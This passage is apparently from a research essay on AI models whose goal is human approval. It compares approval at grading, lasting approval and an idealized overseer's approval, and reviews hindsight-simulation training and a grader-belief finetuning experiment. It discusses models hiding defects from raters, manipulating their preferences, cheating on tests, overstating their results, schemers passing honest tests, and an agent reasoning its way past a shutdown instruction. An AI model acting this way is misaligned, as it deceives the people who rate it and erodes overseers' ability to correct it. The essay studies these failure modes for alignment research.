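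The developers couldn't tempt an approval-seeker with control over the reward, so they would have to offer it approval. They could truthfully tell the model that the rater will judge the sales report from a one-page summary, and that the developers will read the full transcript afterwards. A model that wants approval only at grading would hide the defect. A model that wants lasting approval would realize that the rater might later learn what the transcript contains, so it would make the honest repair and pass the test.

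The developers could promise never to tell the rater the truth, but keeping that promise would mean leaving her deceived. The promise also wouldn't help if the model wanted the developers' approval as well as hers.

Redwood Research predicts something similar about models that want influence through deployment. Such a model would turn down a high reward for bad behaviour because taking it could get the model removed. Redwood also warns that developers who keep discarding the models that fail may be left with models that are better at avoiding notice. The same could happen with approval. Honest tests would remove the models that want approval at grading, but both honest models and those that want lasting approval would pass.

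A model that cares only slightly about lasting approval would still fail the test. Suppose the model gives weight v to lasting approval and 1 − v to approval at grading, and the test offers it approval that is certain at grading but certain to be lost later. Taking the offer scores 1 − v. The honest repair scores 0.7 for both kinds of approval, and therefore 0.7 overall, so the model takes the offer if v is below 0.3.

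Developers could instead change what the model believes about later events. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) considers current reward-seeking more likely to be an end in itself than a means to a later goal. To detect reward-seeking that serves a later goal, it proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goals and seeing if its behaviour changes. A similar test for approval would teach one copy of a model that raters always hear about audits and another copy that they never do. A model that wants approval only at grading should behave the same either way, while one that wants lasting approval should be more honest when it expects raters to hear. A schemer that fears exposure should also be more honest in that case, so the test couldn't distinguish it from a model that wants lasting approval.

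### A model that wants nobody to notice

Sam Marks describes an AI that wants developers never to notice anything they would want to fix. This goal is close to the second approval goal but does not include approval.

Such a model might be candid about the sales report. If it leaves a repair unfinished and notes that time ran out, nobody has a reason to change the model, whereas they would if the audit found a defect it had concealed. However, the model would hide evidence about itself, such as a habit of cheating on tests, even from a rater who would think better of it for confessing. It would also favour fewer audits and less monitoring. A model that sums approval over time, by contrast, might welcome more reviews if it expected to do well in them.

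Marks's model would behave perfectly in an honest test, because taking the offer is behavior that developers would want to fix. Redwood Research expects the motive to be mixed with other drives that make the model useful.

### Raters who change

The rater might also withdraw her approval because she comes to want something different, with or without the model's help, and not because she learned a fact. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health. She would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

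They represent a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions by a state θ, which the AI's actions can change. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so one action can be good according to Alice's earlier state and bad according to her later one. In a simpler example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist and is worth −100 to him as he was. Each later showing is worth +100 to him as he has become. What the AI should do depends on which Bob counts:

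| Whose judgment counts | Best action when Bob starts out unconverted |
| --- | --- |
| Bob as he is at each step | Convert him, if there are at least three steps |
| Bob as he ends up | Convert him, even if there is only one step |
| Bob as he starts out | Leave him alone |
| Every Bob that he could become, each of whom must prefer the AI's behaviour to inaction | Leave him alone |

The rule that looks safest, letting the earlier self decide, will keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he already is one when the AI learns his preferences. It can also lead an AI to change someone in a way he'll dislike. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he doesn't pursue it. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he then dislikes. Requiring every possible self to agree avoids these results, but often the AI can then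 do nothing at all. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows bad influence or is too cautious to be useful.

Carroll and colleagues don't discuss models with approval as a goal, but their objectives correspond roughly to the three time spans. Summed approval works like the first row, because each moment is judged by the rater as she is at that moment. Approval at grading is usually closer to the second row. They compare ordinary RLHF to that row's objective because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. A model whose goal is approval that is never withdrawn needs approval only from the versions of Ruth that come to exist, not from every possible version. Once she approves, the easiest way to satisfy this goal may be to keep her from changing.

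Whether the earlier or the later self should count depends on the case, because the later Ruth may have learned something or the model may have worn her down. Training favours the later self in either case, if she enters the ratings. Carlsmith makes a similar point about reward. A model could in principle keep aiming at whatever the 2023 reward process would have scored highly, but he thinks this is less likely than aiming at the current process, because training in 2024 would penalize the model wherever the two processes differ.

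A longer time span therefore has mixed effects, and Carroll and colleagues identify three. It gives the system time for kinds of influence that take many steps, and more time for that influence to increase reward. For a simple class of problems with two possible reward functions, they prove that if changing a person yields a higher average reward, a system that counts each moment's reward will change him once it plans far enough ahead. But a longer span also lets the system take delayed drawbacks into account. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans further ahead may stop using it. The audit is also a delayed drawback. Persuading a rater over many months that small errors don't matter has no such drawback if she never changes her mind again.

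### Ratings after the consequences

OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 and explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That weighting should discourage flattery that users come to resent, but it also rewards the model for effects that appear well after a conversation, including changes in what users want.

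Another option is to show raters the consequences before they judge. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots in two ways. In both, a larger language model played a customer who needed a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the chatbot for information. For ordinary RLHF, the customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. For *hindsight simulation*, the customer first decided what to buy and saw a simulated outcome, such as finding that the television wasn't 8K. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

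The researchers then tested a chatbot of each kind on 200 people. After making their decisions, people who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
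| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At first people liked both chatbots about equally, so a model whose goal was only this first approval would have had no reason to prefer honest advice. They rated the two differently once they knew what they had bought. The participants chose from a few fixed questions and received replies written in advance, so the study doesn't show how either chatbot would do in a free conversation. The researchers trained these chatbots only on shopping, but the hindsight version also did better on general tests. On questions that check for made-up answers, where higher is better, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the untrained model and 0.38 for the immediate-rating version. Sycophancy scores,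 where lower is better, changed much less: 0.685 for the untrained model, 0.700 for the immediate-rating version and 0.667 for the hindsight version.

In the sales-report example, hindsight simulation would amount to holding the audit before the rating. Concealment would then win approval at grading with probability 0.9(1 − q), so even a model that ignores everything after the grading would have to account for the audit. The simulation also keeps q out of the model's control, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the model told the rater. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate errors in the simulation because the chatbot has no incentive to create them.

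Simulated hindsight works well for a shop, where a table lists each product's true features. A simulated audit of the sales report can't reveal a double-counted order if only the model has that information, and it may even predict a good outcome. Hindsight also doesn't determine whether a chatbot learns the goal of getting customers the right television or only of pleasing them once they have seen the picture. The chatbot would give the same advice with either goal until it met a customer who couldn't tell 8K from 4K.

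## The approval of a present rater and of an idealized overseer

A customer who can't tell 8K from 4K may approve of the wrong television for as long as she owns it. Asking her again next year won't help, because she still won't know the resolution. A model could instead aim for what she would approve of if she knew the resolution, even if she never finds out. Its goal would then be the approval of an *idealized overseer*, a hypothetical version of the rater with more information, time and reflection than the real one.

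In the earlier notation, H₀ and H₁(a) are Hugh's states before and after action a. Let I be whatever process turns an ordinary judge into an idealized one. A model can then aim at either of these:

- Present approval, R(a, H₁(a)): the rating that the actual Hugh gives once the agent has acted
- Idealized approval, R(a, I(H₀)): the rating that an improved Hugh would give

### Four things to change about a judge

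An idealized Ruth could differ from the real one in four ways. She could have more information, such as the full transcript and next month's invoices as well as the model's summary. She could have a week to decide instead of ten minutes. She could be free of error and pressure, so that she never misreads a column and nobody is waiting for her to sign off. Her values could also change, so that she loses her grudge against the contractor who wrote the original program, or cares more about customers she will never meet.

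Ruth can have more information and time, and make fewer mistakes, without changing her standards. She then wants the same things from a repair and is better at telling whether she got them. If her values change, she may want something else, and it is less obvious that the approval is still Ruth's.

In practice, the adjustments are hard to separate. Carlsmith's work on idealized values as a theory of ethics describes eight people whose present attitudes seem mistaken. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings, and he would stop caring if he knew. Harriet has a sadistic wish for her co-worker to fail, and wishes she didn't have it. Carlsmith points out that, of the eight, only Alfred's attitude is straightforwardly a mistake about the facts. Information about the co-worker can't settle which of Harriet's two wishes should survive, so someone who idealizes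 her has to decide.

### From a desk to the end of reflection

The least idealized judge is the present rater, who supplies the ratings in most training on human feedback. Christiano's Hugh is slightly more idealized, since he understands the situation and has time to think. Christiano suggests defining Hugh's judgment as what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions.

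Christiano's earlier proposal, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), went much further. In it he tried to describe exactly how to find out what is good, without describing what is good, a strategy the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*. In outline, the proposal takes a computer emulation of a human, puts it in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources, and adopts whatever values the emulation eventually settles on. Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

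In the best-known proposal of this kind, the older *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what humanity would wish for if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*. In a harder example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but says that Steve is a danger to others. If his hatred faded, Fred would be horrified by what he had wanted, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of his volition. A model that wanted the present Fred's approval might help him plan the killing.

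Strictly, this proposal is about what people would want, while approval is a judgment on something already proposed or done. But a model that wanted the extrapolated Fred to approve of its choices would still hand over box B.

| Judge | Information | Time | Error and pressure | Values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth now | A summary and some test output | Minutes | Those of an ordinary working day | Her own |
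| Hugh at his desk | An understanding of the agent's situation | A few hours | Normal conditions | Very probably his own |
| The emulated human | Whatever it can discover with vast computing power | As long as it likes | Depends on its environment | Whatever it settles on |
| Humanity's extrapolated volition | What people would know if they knew more | Far beyond a lifetime | Contradictions reduced where possible | Those people wish they had |

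### What manipulation no longer buys

The persuasive memo raised Hugh's rating of the half repair from 0.2 to 0.9. An idealized Hugh who knows which customers the errors will drive away might rate it 0.1, and the agent can't change that rating by sending the real Hugh a memo, flattering him, forging a test result or deleting a log file. The approval-directed rule also removes the motive to change Hugh, but it keeps any mistake he would make today. A well-informed judge makes fewer of those mistakes, so an agent has fewer to find.

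This is the best argument for idealizing, but it depends on which version of Ruth the idealization starts from. Suppose a model estimates in December what Ruth would think on reflection. The natural reading starts from Ruth as she is in December. If the model has spent the autumn persuading her that small errors don't matter, her reflection starts from that opinion and may build on it. Developers could prevent this by starting from Ruth as she was on 1 January. The estimate would then leave out anything she really learned in February, unless the January Ruth would have worked it out for herself.

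A model whose goal is the idealized Ruth's approval can also still manipulate the actual Ruth as a means to that goal. If the model confidently predicts that the idealized Ruth would approve of a repair, the actual Ruth becomes an obstacle, because she might reject it. Lying to her doesn't conflict with the goal unless the idealized Ruth would object to the lie. She probably would, since few people like to learn that someone deceived them for their own good, but whether the model lies now depends on its prediction of her objections. If the goal is the actual Ruth's approval, the model at least has to obtain it from her, and she can refuse.

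Yudkowsky saw this danger between people. He thought a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He thought powerful AI systems would call for different precautions, and his proposal goes beyond what people would readily agree to.

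A reader raised a stranger exception when Christiano published the 2012 proposal. The emulated human has a very long time to think, and might work out how the AI would respond to different verdicts. It may then choose a verdict partly for that reason, so the AI's nature influences the judge without the AI sending any message. Another participant answered that the emulation should take no input and deliver its result without consulting the AI. That prevents direct communication, but it can't stop a clever judge from reasoning about who will read the answer. The problem hardly arises when a person has only a few hours to judge.

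### A verdict that nobody has given

An agent can learn what Ruth thinks of a repair by showing it to her, but it has to predict what an idealized Ruth would think. That prediction may be so inaccurate that it cancels the benefit of having a better judge.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the actual Ruth is right about 80% of repairs and that the agent predicts her verdict correctly 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the agent acts correctly when both are right or when both are wrong, since the errors then cancel:

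0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

Suppose that the idealized Ruth is right 98% of the time and that the agent predicts her with accuracy p. The agent then acts correctly with probability

0.98p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.96p,

which is more than 0.77 only if p is above about 0.78. At p = 0.9 idealizing helps a good deal, raising the figure to 0.88. At p = 0.7 it does harm.

The developers can measure how well the agent predicts the actual Ruth, because they can ask her. They can only approximate p, for example by giving Ruth three days, the complete logs and an AI assistant, and checking whether the agent predicted what she then said. This tests the agent's predictions about a Ruth slightly closer to the ideal one, and the developers have to extrapolate from there.

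That is largely why Christiano came to prefer rating actions to rating whole futures. He writes that people might have to become radically wiser and settle every open question about what they value before they could judge a future that spans billions of years. They can judge an action knowing only what the agent knows. In his example, which also uses a diamond and two boxes, an overseer with at least as much evidence and time as the agent can say which box is more likely to hold the diamond without finding out where it is. Predicting his verdict then serves the agent as well as predicting the diamond's location. People can also do this much reflection in practice, with help from AI systems, so their ratings can serve as training data.

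An agent may need foresight that it can get only from judgments about whole worlds. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compares maximizing the expected value of U(w), how good he would judge a world w to be after idealized reflection, with maximizing U′(a), the corresponding score for an action a. He leaves open whether U′ is a satisfactory replacement for U.

A hypothetical verdict also gives the agent a reason to investigate what the verdict would be. One reader of the 2012 proposal worried that an AI might use enormous resources to compute what the emulated human would decide. An AI might also see a reason to take apart its user's brain to learn what the user values. Christiano again replies that the AI could easily predict the user's disapproval. That reply works if the judge rates the investigation itself as an action, but not if the judge rates only the final result.

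### When reflection goes somewhere strange

Calling an overseer "idealized" doesn't ensure that the process used to define its judgments is sound. Yudkowsky gives the example of a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves as his wishes. This process would still give a verdict on every question, and an agent seeking its approval would pursue those verdicts just as competently. A more realistic problem is that reflection may not improve a person's judgments unless he is capable enough to begin with. A reader asked Christiano how anyone could be sure that an ordinary intelligent human meets this threshold.

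Christiano himself worries that reflection could change a person's priorities even when it works as designed. After thinking for a very long time, or discovering that he exists inside a thought experiment, the person might care less about the real world or decide that he is living in a simulation. Christiano considers this problem particularly severe for his 2012 proposal and much milder for a few hours of thought at a desk, which leave little time for such changes. This is another reason for his plan to strengthen overseers gradually, since small changes are easier to predict.

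Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how far a volition has moved from the person it started with. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. Fred would agree with a short-distance result as soon as he heard it, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. *Spread* is how unpredictable or random the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

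An approval-seeker could also give a judge's endorsements less weight the further she is from people today, while letting her warnings keep more of their weight. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

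Under this rule, an agent that repairs invoices would ask the actual Ruth before making any repair that only a remote version of her would like, and would drop any repair that such a version would probably regret. A model that only maximized expected idealized approval would not follow this rule, and would bake the cheesecakes if doing so had an 80% chance of a huge reward.

### Ideal advisers

Philosophers have long used hypothetical judges for a different purpose, to explain what makes things good or right. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. For Peter Railton, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning.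 Michael Smith holds that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and he expects fully rational people to agree with one another.

Railton's double "want" matters for a model whose goal is idealized approval. A fully informed Ruth understands every line of the invoice program and has no use for comments in the code, but the actual Ruth needs them. The model should therefore aim for what the informed Ruth would approve of for the actual Ruth. If it aims for what the informed Ruth would like for herself, it will deliver a repair that the actual Ruth can't read.

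Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of such theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some link to what moves her, and that the motives she would have with full information are better than those she has in ignorance. The theories need both intuitions, but much of the criticism holds that the two conflict, because the more information the adviser has, the weaker her link to the person she advises.

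Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" from which we could see everything our possible lives would hold. David Sobel had argued a year earlier that no single adviser could occupy it. Part of what it is like to live a sheltered life is not knowing the alternatives, so an adviser who knows them can't know that life from the inside. Even if she lived each life in turn and forgot it before the next, she would still have to compare them at the end as a particular person. Rosati adds that people with different characters respond differently to the same life. Anyone able to appreciate every possible life might be so unlike the original person that her preferences would have no special authority over that person's life.

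These objections are weak when an idealized Ruth judges invoice repairs, because she needs the logs and the customers' complaints and can read them without living anyone else's life. They are stronger when the model's goal is her idealized approval of a plan to close her department, because she would have to judge what kinds of life are worth having.

Carlsmith's objection applies even to a judge with perfect information, since there may be many ways to idealize one person, and the idealized versions may disagree. Suppose that a novel that contains no falsehoods turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert him too. The version of him who has read everything may have seen something important, or the novel may have brainwashed him. After reading it, he would say that he had seen something important, but he denies this now. The order in which he learns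 things may matter as well, as it does in ordinary life, where meeting one person at the right moment can determine what someone reads, where he lives and what he believes.

Carlsmith finds a problem with each way of choosing the right procedure for idealizing a person. The facts alone don't determine how much weight to give to simplicity or empathy. A person's present opinions about how he should reflect may conflict or be mistaken. If the idealized person chooses the procedure, the definition is circular, and almost any procedure can qualify, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well endorse the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't end the regress. If ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, with ten more copies approving each step, one can still ask why the procedure uses ten copies rather than a hundred.

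Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers theories on which the idealized preferences of a community of advisers constitute the moral facts. If advisers can disagree even when idealized, such a theory needs a rule for combining their preferences, as does a model with many raters. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested weighing the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. A different weighting could reverse that result.

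Carlsmith still finds some use for idealization. Few of his possible selves seem likely to want to eat as many bricks as they can, so he can treat that desire as a mistake without deciding which self is the true one. Almost any improved Ruth would likewise object to a forged test result. Idealized selves disagree on harder questions, and Carlsmith thinks a person then has to choose which advisers to trust.

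A trained model that seeks idealized approval implicitly chooses one way of idealizing the overseer, and its developers may not know which. When several idealizations seem equally good, the model can settle on one whose overseer would approve of what it was already inclined to do. The models that Khursheed and colleagues trained did something similar with a written constitution, and a model has no such text for an idealized overseer.

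### Praise and praiseworthiness

Ordinary people also seem to want the approval of an idealized judge, even though nobody actually gives it. In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith distinguished the love of praise, which can be satisfied by applause for work the person didn't do, from the love of praiseworthiness. Someone who wants to be praiseworthy judges himself as an impartial and well-informed spectator would, so he gets no satisfaction from undeserved applause and can be satisfied with good work that nobody notices.

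A model that wanted to be praiseworthy would only need to deserve Ruth's approval, while the earlier model that sought earned approval would also need to receive it. The first model could still achieve its goal if Ruth died before judging the repair or never opened the file.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes suggests how such a wish could arise in people. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with a built-in reward function, and he calls one part of that function Approval Reward. It is strongest when a person is with someone else, say Zoe, and each is paying attention to the other. The person feels good if Zoe seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. The person then comes to feel this reward in similar situations, including when Zoe is absent and the person only imagines what she would think. Byrnes thinks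 this is why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He expects the robot to end up wanting to be *noticed* following the rules, and to be willing to deceive her. The button responds only to what the owner sees, whereas Approval Reward also responds to the person's own thoughts and plans, so the person can't hide a shabby plan from the Zoe he imagines.

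The theory rests on a circuit in the hypothalamus that is still hypothetical. The behaviour it explains is familiar, though, and the contrast with the robot doesn't depend on where in the brain the reward comes from. On this account, a wish for approval persists without an audience because the reward reacts to intentions.

The same mechanism lets a short-lived feeling support a long plan. Byrnes thinks that someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually starts getting the reward at once, as pride in the saving and in what friends think, or would think, of it. A model with a similar drive could work towards distant results without planning for approval that comes after the episode.

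The imagined Zoe is an unusual judge by the four measures. She knows far more than the real Zoe about what the person is thinking, but she has the real Zoe's values and the person's own mistaken beliefs about everything else. If Zoe admires underhanded business tactics, the person can feel proud of hiding the defect in the sales report. Smith's impartial spectator would have to correct for this, but nothing in Approval Reward does so.

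It is also unclear whether AI systems have the drive. Language models learn from human writing and show some of the behaviour that goes with it, but Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether more capable models would still show that behaviour. He expects agents built mainly by reinforcement learning to lack the drive unless programmers put it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do.

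### Whether idealized approval collapses into caring about outcomes

Let V(w) be how good a world w is, and let J(w) be the idealized judge's rating of it. Suppose she is always right, so that J(w) = V(w) for every world an agent could bring about. The expected rating of each action then equals its expected value. An agent that wants her approval is therefore outcome-directed, because it makes the same choices as an agent that wants good outcomes, and no experiment on those choices could tell the two apart.

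J and V could match because the judge *tracks* what is good. In an example that Carlsmith takes from the philosopher David Enoch, the ideal judge of the time is the person whose answer matches the actual time. Her answer doesn't determine what time it is, so an agent that cares about the time should stop listening to her if it finds a better clock. Alternatively, the judge's verdict may *make* things good, as ideal-adviser theories hold. In that case, there is no independent fact for the judge to get wrong, so the agent can't find a more accurate source.

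The difference appears when reflection leads to strange conclusions. Suppose Ruth, after a thousand years of thought, would conclude that elegant code matters and correct billing doesn't. An agent can either apply an ugly patch that bills every customer correctly or write an elegant program that overcharges one customer in fifty.

| What the agent wants | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Correct invoices | Applies the patch |
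| Whatever is good, with Ruth's verdict as evidence | Applies the patch, if it has good reason to think her reflection went wrong |
| Whatever is good, where Ruth's verdict makes it good | Writes the elegant program |
| The idealized Ruth's approval | Writes the elegant program |

Wanting an idealized overseer's approval is the same as caring about what is good if her verdict makes things good. If she only tracks what is good, the two goals lead to different actions wherever she errs and the agent can tell. On either view, wanting her approval is not the same as caring about invoices.

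Wanting the idealized Ruth's approval can differ from wanting working invoices even when she never errs, if the model wants approval for its own work. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of repairing the program and a second model has a 99% chance. A model that wants working invoices hands the job over, but one that wants the idealized Ruth to approve of its repair keeps the job, because it needs to make a repair for her to approve. If she rates the choice of who does the repair instead, the model that wants her approval also hands the job over, because she would think best of it for doing so. A model that wants to be praiseworthy could do either, depending on whether it wants credit for the program or for the decision.

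The goals may also differ in how firmly an agent holds them. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, since keeping it makes a cure more likely. Byrnes argues that human desires shaped by Approval Reward don't give people the same reason to preserve them. People mostly want to have the desires that those they admire would admire, and if their friends respect someone who changes his mind, they are content to change theirs. A model that wanted the approval of an idealized overseer might likewise accept retraining if the overseer would approve of it.

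It also matters whether the overseer rates a single action or the future as a whole. Christiano considers an agent that has firm instructions to switch off but believes it could serve its users better by staying on. If it acts on the overseer's rating of that one action, and he would rate switching off more highly, it switches off. If it aims at the future he would rate most highly after long reflection, the instruction is one consideration among many, and the agent may conclude that he would have wanted it to continue.

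## Whether training produces approval-seeking, and what tests on models show

These goals matter in practice only if training produces a model that has one of them. Developers pick tasks and graders, not the model's goal, and training keeps whatever scores well. That may be the pursuit of a single goal or a large collection of habits.

### Why a simple goal might win

In his essay for Redwood Research, Mallen names three kinds of motivation that could each score about as high as possible: those of fitness-seekers, those of schemers, and *kludges*. A kludge is a mixture of motives that are less directly tied to selection but together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Since all three score about equally well, which one training produces must depend on something else, such as how simple each is.

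A fitness-seeker has one goal that applies to every task. Every training task can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader wants, whereas only invoice tasks strengthen a habit of checking invoice totals. A schemer also has a single goal, but it has to reason further that it should score well because that leads to power, and stop if it doesn't. The part about stopping never affects its behavior in training, so Mallen suggests that this part might fade, leaving a model that wants to score well for its own sake.

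This argument favours any goal close to selection, and Mallen concludes that reward is not special among them. He doesn't apply the argument to a rater's approval, but approval fits it fairly well, because it is relevant to every task that someone judges, needs no long-term plan, and comes only a few steps before the weight update. Mallen also allows for a messier reward-seeker that pursues a rough sense of scoring well on the task. In practice, that model could be hard to distinguish from one that pursues a rough sense of pleasing whoever is scoring.

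Approval may even be a more likely goal than reward, although this is an inference and not a published finding. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has learned from a large body of human writing, much of it about people trying to please parents, teachers and bosses. Reward, in the sense of the number a training algorithm uses, appears mostly in technical texts. If training builds goals from concepts the model already has, it could easily build the goal "make the grader think well of this". Højmark and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they treat the user, the grader and the developer as natural concepts that any capable model has reason to represent. But "score" and "grade" are familiar words too, so approval's advantage is probably small.

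Mallen doesn't think fitness-seekers are certain to arise. Developers can use *inoculation prompting*, which means instructing the model during training to do what would otherwise count as cheating. A model that follows instructions can then score nearly as well as one that aims for a high score.

### Why habits might do as well

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Alex Turner's 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*. Højmark and colleagues cite it for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without reasoning about reward or even representing it. For example, the boat that circled a lagoon for points presumably had no concept of a grader. A model can also earn approval without reasoning about it, as when it flatters people out of habit.

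A model that aims to please Ruth also still has to learn how to find a double-counted order and that Ruth likes short summaries. Once it has learned such things, the goal adds little on familiar tasks. The goal becomes useful when the grader or the task is new, because the model can then work out what to do without further training. So the more varied the training, the stronger the reason to expect it to produce such a goal.

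The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist makes this objection testable in *models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* (2026). A *reward-instilled reflex* stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation, while *flexible reward-pursuit* changes when the model learns that something else will be rewarded. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on METR's tasks that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. Yet nostalgebraist uses the same model almost daily for programming and hardly ever sees it cheat.

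To nostalgebraist, the bad behaviour that does appear in ordinary use looks like reflex. For example, Claude Opus tends to make its work sound more successful than it is. A model that wanted the user's approval would stop once it knew the user disliked this. Opus readily acknowledges that the user dislikes it, but getting it to stop is almost impossible.

This is decent evidence against a goal of pleasing the user. It is weaker evidence against a goal of pleasing the grader, because a user's complaint need not affect a model that always acts as if it were in training. To rule out that second goal, an experiment would have to change the model's beliefs about its grader.

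Bronson Schoen, who had worked on such an experiment, objected in the comments that models often cheat in everyday coding too, and that they do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The blogger had already accepted the second point and was claiming only that the behaviour depends on context. Another commenter asked why models that attack testing software don't also try to hijack the AI judges that score their conversations. If approval-seeking were common, those judges would be an obvious target. A few verbal tricks may already satisfy the judges, or the models may be unable to hijack them, but nobody in the discussion had a good explanation.

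Automatic tests are another reason for doubt. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, a program checks the model's answer, and nostalgebraist has heard that more of this training is the main difference between recent models and their predecessors. Because a unit test has no opinions, a model that gets most of its reward from tests could learn to care about passing them without ever caring what anyone thinks. However, Schoen says it seems to be standard practice for AI graders to score work against rubrics that other models have written, including work that tests can't easily check, such as software design. In those cases the reward depends on a judgment again, though an AI grader makes it instead of Ruth.

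### What each conflict favours

A model earns the same score whether it pursues reward, present approval or idealized approval, as long as Ruth judges correctly and the software records what she decides. Training can favour one of these goals over another only when Ruth misjudges or the software records her decision incorrectly.

| What happens in training | Goals that score best |
| --- | --- |
| Ruth judges correctly and the record is accurate | All three tie |
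| A bad repair can fool Ruth | Reward and present approval |
| The model can raise the recorded rating without convincing Ruth | Reward |
| Ruth sees the consequences before she rates | All three nearly tie |

Suppose that, in 1,000 training episodes, a model could gain by fooling Ruth in 40 and by altering the record in 2. These numbers are invented, but raters probably do make more mistakes than databases. A model that wanted an idealized Ruth's approval would pass up all 42 opportunities, while one that wanted the actual Ruth's approval would pass up only 2. Training would therefore push fairly hard against idealized approval but hardly distinguish actual approval from reward. If the company then secured its database, those 2 opportunities would disappear, and the outcome would depend on whether actual approval or reward was easier for the model to learn as a goal.

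Better raters don't reverse this. If Ruth checks more carefully, a model that wants her present approval will do honest work, and its ratings will match those of a model that wanted honest work all along. As long as the model seeking present approval predicts Ruth well, a model seeking idealized approval can at most match its ratings. But if the first model underestimates how closely she checks, it will try to fool her and fail. It may also be simpler to learn what a well-informed person would think than to learn one rater's blind spots.

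### A test of what models follow

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment that changes what a model believes about its grader. They measure reward-seeking by how much the model's behaviour changes in response.

The obvious way to test whether a model seeks reward is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but capable models treat this as a possible test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. Another model also did what the users preferred, reasoning that the real graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass such a test by appearing not to seek reward.

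So the researchers changed the models' beliefs by *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and manuals that treat some false claim as true. The procedure works like this:

1. Choose a pair of coding styles that exclude each other, such as single and double quotation marks.
2. Finetune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards one style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite.
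3. Finetune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the style.

Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, split equally between the two authorities. The documents described only what the authorities liked and never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't just imitate an example. If f is the style, G the grader and D the other authority, then

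grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate_f(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

If the first copy uses double quotes in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed habit has a gap of zero, and a model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. When averaging, the researchers use log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only a few points before reaching that limit. A rise from 95% to 99% is 4 points but multiplies the odds by about five.

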